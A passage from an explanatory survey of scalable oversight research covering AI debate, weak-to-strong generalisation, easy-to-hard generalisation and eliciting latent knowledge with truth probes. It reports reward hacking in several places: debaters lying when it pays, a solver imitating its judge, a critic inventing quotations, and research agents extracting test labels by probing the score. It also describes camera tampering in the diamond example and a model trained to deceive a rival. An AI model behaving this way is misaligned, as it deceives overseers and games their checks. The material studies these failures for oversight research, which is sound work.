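Random errors by the judge make debate fail gradually and visibly, as they do in RLHF. If the judge's accuracy on the last claim falls from 95% to 60%, the honest debater still wins more often than it loses, but training would need about 20 times as many debates.

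Debate can fail abruptly when judges make systematic errors. Once judges are wrong about one kind of claim more than half the time, debaters can win by steering toward claims of that kind, and training makes them do so more often. As in RLHF, this can happen without any visible sign.

Obfuscation in the original game combines the two. As arguments get longer, the honest debater's chance of finding the flaw may fall slowly, from 90% to 60% to 40%. But somewhere between 60% and 40%, lying starts to earn more reward than honesty, and training begins to encourage lying instead. The judge would see little sign of this, because almost every claim she checks is true. The same can happen if one debater becomes much more capable than the other.

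Prover–estimator debate is designed so that developers can see when training has failed. If the system can't find stable arguments that it understands, Alice's average reward falls below a known level. This protection requires Bob to be close to the Bob in the proof and the judge to be reliable at the end. If Bob is too weak, Alice can earn a high reward for wrong answers, and training would appear to have worked.

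Some warning signs apply to any version of debate. Developers can ask the judge for her opinion after each statement, and if it is still changing at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. Irving and colleagues would also reward debaters for admitting that they can't answer, provided they can show why. Developers would notice if debaters did this too often to be useful, but they would find it harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and instead gave a confident answer that its opponent couldn't refute.

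## Debate between AI systems: what the experiments found

To test whether lying is harder than exposing a lie, researchers need debaters who have an advantage over the judge. They can hide information from the judge, for example by letting only the debaters read a story, or they can show her everything and use debaters who are better at the task. Hidden information is the easier case, because a debater can show the judge what she is missing. If she would understand the story, the right quotation may settle the question. Quoting a proof won't help a judge who has all of it and can't tell whether it is valid, so the debaters have to explain any flaw in a way she can check. People overseeing work beyond their ability will often be in this second position, so only experiments that show the judge everything test whether debate would help them.

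### When the judge lacks information

In 2018 AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters extra information instead of extra skill. The judge was a small neural network that could identify a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until each had shown three. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. The judge then picked the more likely of the two digits, and it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels and 85.2% of the time after a debate.

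These figures exaggerate the benefit because the judge chose among ten digits when unaided but only two in the debate. In another version, the judge chose among all ten digits in the debate too, and any mistake counted as a win for the dishonest program. The honest program won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four in that version.

The programs were not trained to debate, but before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations to optimise it against the judge. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the programs could only reveal pixels that were part of the digit. The honest program couldn't show that a 5 was not an 8 by pointing to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

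Most later experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the AI. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, to represent a worst case of RLHF. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that consultancy also resembles ordinary use of AI, because a user usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

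Michael and colleagues had people judge debates about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges almost always started close to 50–50. With human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average.

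When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues had not optimised GPT-4 against the judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, they were right only 74% of the time. Consultancy may therefore have looked safer with GPT-4 only because GPT-4 was bad at deception.

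*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but did optimise the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges were right in both studies.

| Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
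| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Models were also more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. This is direct evidence that lying was harder than telling the truth in these debates, though the verified quotations helped the honest side.

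Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates, rather than choosing the best of 16 arguments from an unchanged model. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), was the first to report that such training made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had shown no significant gain. Recchia and colleagues note that the strongest alternative to debate in one of these training studies was "double consultancy", where the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. Much of the benefit of debate over ordinary consultancy may therefore come from hearing both sides, whether or not they reply to each other.

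### When the judge can see everything

Some of debate's gain in the story experiments came from finding evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Beating consultancy can be easy, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time may leave the judge worse off than with no help.

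Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting models defend answers they had chosen. A strong model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzle. In debates, a second copy of the model then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers did not train the debaters or optimise them against the judge. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

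| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
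| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but the size of this generator–verifier gap did not predict where debate would help. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and brought no gain in the other two. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this link as a hypothesis. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy on questions about images, but that the judge's accuracy likewise depended on which models were paired.

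When debate did help, the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of the verdicts. In this experiment, debate worked much like the critique assistance described earlier, with a model as the judge. The later exchanges, which in theory are supposed to make debate effective, added no measurable benefit, though they might still be useful in training.

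Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, not optimised against the judges, argued over claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, whereas it was about 50% after consultancy. When the judges instead answered a question about a related claim, the gain from debate was about half as large and not statistically significant.

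This experiment falls between the two kinds because Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no secret text, but the debaters still knew facts that the judges didn't. The judges also had no quotation tool to show which facts were genuine. That may be why 57.6% is so far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reached with verified quotations, although the questions also differed.

Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% with single judges to 65.3% with a weighted vote of several people. Discussion between judges was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

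### Training debaters against a judge

A judge that is accurate with untrained debaters may become less accurate once models learn to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

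Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the decline may matter more, because developers without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

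This worked only when critiques had a length limit. Without one, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

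They also trained critics with the answer key, to see whether knowing the truth was enough. One critic learned to classify solutions accurately. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. This is a problem for debate because even honest debaters who always know the right answer still have to persuade the judge.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training at all. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the tasks were programming, puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check them. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge favored lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable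 further gain. A round of rebuttals improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on Lean proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions.

By contrast, DeepMind's preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the solver. The results may differ because Arcadia's method picks the best attempts at each question, whereas a model in training can learn a trick that beats the same critic on every question.

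The evidence so far on prover–estimator debate, which is meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that trained agents did not learn to play as the theory predicts. They instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

### Judges close to the debaters and far below them

Debate may add little when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved only about nine percentage points fewer problems than its debater and was already as good as the critic at recognising wrong answers. But a critic can still help such a judge during training. The DeepMind judge was about as good at the mathematics as the solver was at the start of training, yet without a critic it soon began to reward wrong answers.

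Debate can also help a judge that is far worse than the debaters at the task, as long as the judge can check specific criticisms. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself but gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of its programming problems and gained nothing. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but the judges also reached their verdicts in different ways. In a review of correct verdicts after debates, Gemini 3 Flash had checked the answer for itself 91% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3-4B and 31% for gpt-oss-20B. In consultancies, gpt-oss-20B had done so 82% of the time, so adding a critic led it to check less and mostly summarise the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update that added mathematics, describes a minimum level of capability that a judge needs to benefit from debate.

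Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with language models as judges. When the models were not told to hold a particular prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to exploit. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. The solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations, so it is hard to say why they helped. The judge and the debaters were also closely related models, and the researchers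 caution that people judging a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

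## Training strong models on labels from weaker supervisors

Critiques, decomposition and debate are all meant to improve the overseer's judgments. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* instead trains a stronger model on her judgments even though many are wrong, and relies on the model to learn the task she had in mind rather than her mistakes.

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If her mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, so the rule that best fits her labels is still the correct one. A strong model that trains on enough of her labels can become more accurate than she is. But suppose all her mistakes are on sarcastic reviews, which she takes literally. Then the rule "take every review literally" fits all her labels, and the correct rule fits only 80%. The model will learn the correct rule only if that rule is easier for it to learn,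 perhaps because it learned to recognise sarcasm during earlier training on text.

This approach can work even when judging is no easier than doing, since the labels can be the supervisor's own attempts at the task. It does require the strong model to already have the ability, because faulty labels can bring out an ability but are a poor way to teach one. The task must also be easier for the model to learn than the pattern of the supervisor's errors.

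### Measuring how much the strong model recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

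The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, compares the three results:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

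PGR doesn't show which mistakes remain. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, this student might correct 20 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, copy the other 20, and make 5 new ones. If the 20 copied mistakes are all of one kind, the student could still be useless for that kind of question.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging answers to science questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

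For chess puzzles, the supervisor labelled each position with the move it would play. Students recovered over 40% of the gap in some cases where the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Some students did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. PGR doesn't measure this harm, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and with a model trained on correct labels.

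The results were worst for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most relevant of the three tasks, because RLHF depends on the reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its basic form will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether a system trained against it would exploit its remaining errors.

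### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding a *confidence term*, which rewards the student for trusting its own view. Instead of training toward the supervisor's probability alone, the student trains toward

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, and the student thinks it is right. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. The student therefore becomes more confident in its disagreement. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence at the beginning.

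With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the two models were close in size. It also reinforces the student's own predictions, including wrong ones, so it helps only where the student is usually right when its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels.

No remedy worked in every setting. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess puzzles but brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the preference labels, raised the PGR for reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

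### Errors that are easy to copy

A student trained on unlimited weak labels would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this with limited data too. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

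Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes.

Adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could easily copy it, reduced the average PGR from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term. Another test changed the pattern of the supervisor's errors but kept their number the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on its supervisor when it could reproduce every error exactly.

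Burns and colleagues also warn that the pretraining data may have leaked the answers. It probably included discussions of similar science questions, with correct answers. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 42%. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that was not explicit in the training data, though in this case it was knowledge of things people can easily recognise.

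### What theory adds about systematic errors

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that the student's improvement over its supervisor roughly equals the amount by which the two disagree after training. If the student can represent the correct answers but not the supervisor's errors, it leaves out the errors when it fits the labels as closely as it can, so its remaining disagreements with the supervisor are corrections. If it can also represent the errors, it fits the labels exactly and gains nothing. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

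*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained on systematically biased labels doesn't converge on the right answer, however many labels it gets. Adding a second biased source of labels generally doesn't help. The paper proposes a method with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

But some biases do less damage than others. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading clues. For example, a model that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in pastures may misjudge a cow in a desert. In the paper's theory, the student separates the animal from the background better than the supervisor does. If unusual backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training photographs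 and in the new ones it labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor, given enough labels. If they are more common in one set, the student may fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that a strong model trained on labels from weaker supervisors often did worse than those supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because people learn to judge on problems they can solve and would then have to label very different ones.

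Liu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, which improved results consistently across ten pairs of models. Jeon and colleagues instead use several supervisors and learn during training how much weight to give each one. Their method gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data.

Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. Differences between a supervisor and its student also matter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. The paper's measure of similarity adjusts for chance agreement, because two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time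 will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. After this adjustment, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that models from the same developer also make more similar errors. A company that uses its previous model to supervise the next one may therefore pass on the same blind spots.

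### From easy cases to hard ones

If an overseer judges easy cases well and hard ones badly, she can label only the easy ones and hope the model applies what it learned to the hard ones. This is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It avoids teaching the model her mistakes on hard cases, but it gives the model no guidance about anything found only in those cases.

Early results were promising. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as a model given hard examples. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple planning problems improved results on more complex ones with every method except plain imitation of correct answers. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

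Other results are less favourable. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder ones but did no better than untrained models on the hardest. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The model did worse when it was trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, and also when it was trained on hard problems and tested on easy ones. Training on both gave the best results overall. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty.

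Part of this disagreement may come from what counts as hard. Grade levels reflect what people find difficult, and a college question may be easy for a model that has read the textbook. Kordi and colleagues left human opinion out of their difficulty ranking, so their hard questions are hard for models. Labels on easy questions may therefore be enough for tasks that people can't judge but the model already does well, but not for tasks that are also at the limit of the model's ability.

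Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests training a model on difficult work that people already judge well, such as cryptography, in the hope that the training carries over to AI safety research. He expects this transfer between subjects to be easier than transfer from easy cases to hard ones, but thinks that developers will eventually need both.

### A high score that did not transfer

The highest PGR on a difficult task comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion in predicting which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

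Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the agents' methods in new settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it improved results by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

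Unlike a real overseer, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on the correct labels. Some worked out the labels of individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues detected and disqualified these entries, but correct labels had also guided the search that produced the legitimate methods. The result suggests that good methods exist, but not that anyone could find them for a task where correct labels are unavailable.

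### Noticing failure without correct labels

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has copied every mistake in them, so fit to the labels, the obvious measure of progress, is misleading. An overseer could instead look at how often the student and supervisor disagree. In the earlier example, they agreed on 75 of 100 questions, but the supervisor was right on only 60, so at least 15 of the agreements were shared mistakes. However, this calculation requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy on the hard cases. Frequent disagreement also doesn't prove success, since the student may be making new mistakes of its own.

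Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the student's answers are consistent. In one test, the Claude agents ask the student to compare two responses, then reverse their order and ask again. If the student gives whichever response comes first a 90% chance of being better, it is reacting to the order and not the content. Consistency checks can expose careless errors, but not a wrong rule that the student applies consistently. For example, a student that had learned to prefer the longer response would pass this test every time. The next section covers methods that rely on consistency checks without using any outside labels.

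A strong model is most dangerous when it is confidently wrong where its supervisor has a blind spot. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares four ways of training on preference data about safety and helpfulness, and suggests using the variance in the strong model's confidence as an early warning. Developers can use this warning to decide where to look, but they still need correct labels to find out whether the model is wrong.

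The best evidence may come from running sandwiching experiments, which hold back the correct answers until the end, on tasks similar to the real task. Radhakrishnan recommends using the same models that developers plan to deploy, so that they don't have to extrapolate from weaker ones. He also points out the main weakness of these experiments, which is that a model trying to deceive its developers could probably tell which tasks they can check and behave well only on those.

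## Extracting what a model knows without checking its answers

Training on a weak supervisor's labels still requires someone to judge answers, even if badly. Other methods look for the answer inside the model. If a system has already worked out whether its plan will succeed, an overseer who can extract that conclusion may not have to judge the plan herself.

### The diamond and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions for the vault's machinery, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each one. People judge some of these forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system picks actions whose video should look good to people.

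Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The video looks the same whether or not the diamond is still there, so judging it more carefully won't help. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system could fool those too.

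But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show. It "knows" about the tampering only in this sense. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example when a weaker system runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training:

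- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people are right. When the video is fake, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people label some training cases wrongly, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

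Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translating is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already computed most of what an answer needs. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator, but they want a method that works in the worst case, and this training doesn't rule out the simulator.

### A search for consistent answers

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that turns activations into a single number, such as the probability that a statement is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth probe without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

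1. Answer each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Have the probe give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
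4. Adjust the probe to make the following as small as possible, on average:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also showed the models wrongly answered questions first, to encourage more wrong answers. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall, so the model's activations still contained right answers that its output no longer gave. Burns and colleagues did use the answer key to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

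CCS can find properties other than truth, because many of them are also consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Each pair then adds up to 1 and the smaller probability is always 0, so the total is zero, the best possible score. Which property the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

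To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes detected the added word perfectly. When the researchers instead added what a character called Alice thought of each review, the probes predicted her opinion, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her opinion matched the proposed answer. In another test, they described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. The prompt didn't include her opinion of the text in question, but almost half the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given.

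Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem. A person's beliefs are largely consistent too, and a model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what different people believe. A search for consistency could therefore find a human simulator even without human labels. Researchers could examine every feature that looks like knowledge if there were only a few. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there will be so few, because a model of internet text has reason to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

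### Truth probes trained on labels

Researchers can also train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to statements they can't check. They usually measure success by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Results conflict on whether such probes work on material they weren't trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

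Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained probes on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This is a serious failure for oversight, because in these cases what a person believes differs from the truth. Yet a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. A general signal of truth exists in the activations, but finding it required labelled examples of the model giving in to users. The model may also make little use of this signal, since pushing its activations along the general direction made its answers slightly worse.

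A probe can be perfectly accurate on its training material and still get other kinds of statements backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were trained on simple statements without the word "not". Probes on the model's early layers then ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order, while those on the middle layers handled negation well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen with deception. Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. Its AUROC on conversations with rivals was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the first probe's low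 score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. In a related test, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals, so no test on allies could have shown which to trust.

This is a small version of the ELK problem, and it was easy to solve because Jayabahu had labels for the deceptive cases. The game is also very simple, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit instead, none of the versions he tested deceived reliably.

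### Labels that predict one another

Instead of reading activations, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose a model sees 100 solutions to mathematics problems, each labelled true or false. If the labels follow correctness, the model can predict any one of them from the other 99. If they are random, it can't. The method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

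α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem correct. Without the check for contradictions, the search could label everything "true", which is easy to predict but useless.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as it goes on, which helps it recover from poor early choices. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

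The table compares the accuracy of ICM with that of CCS and of training on existing labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

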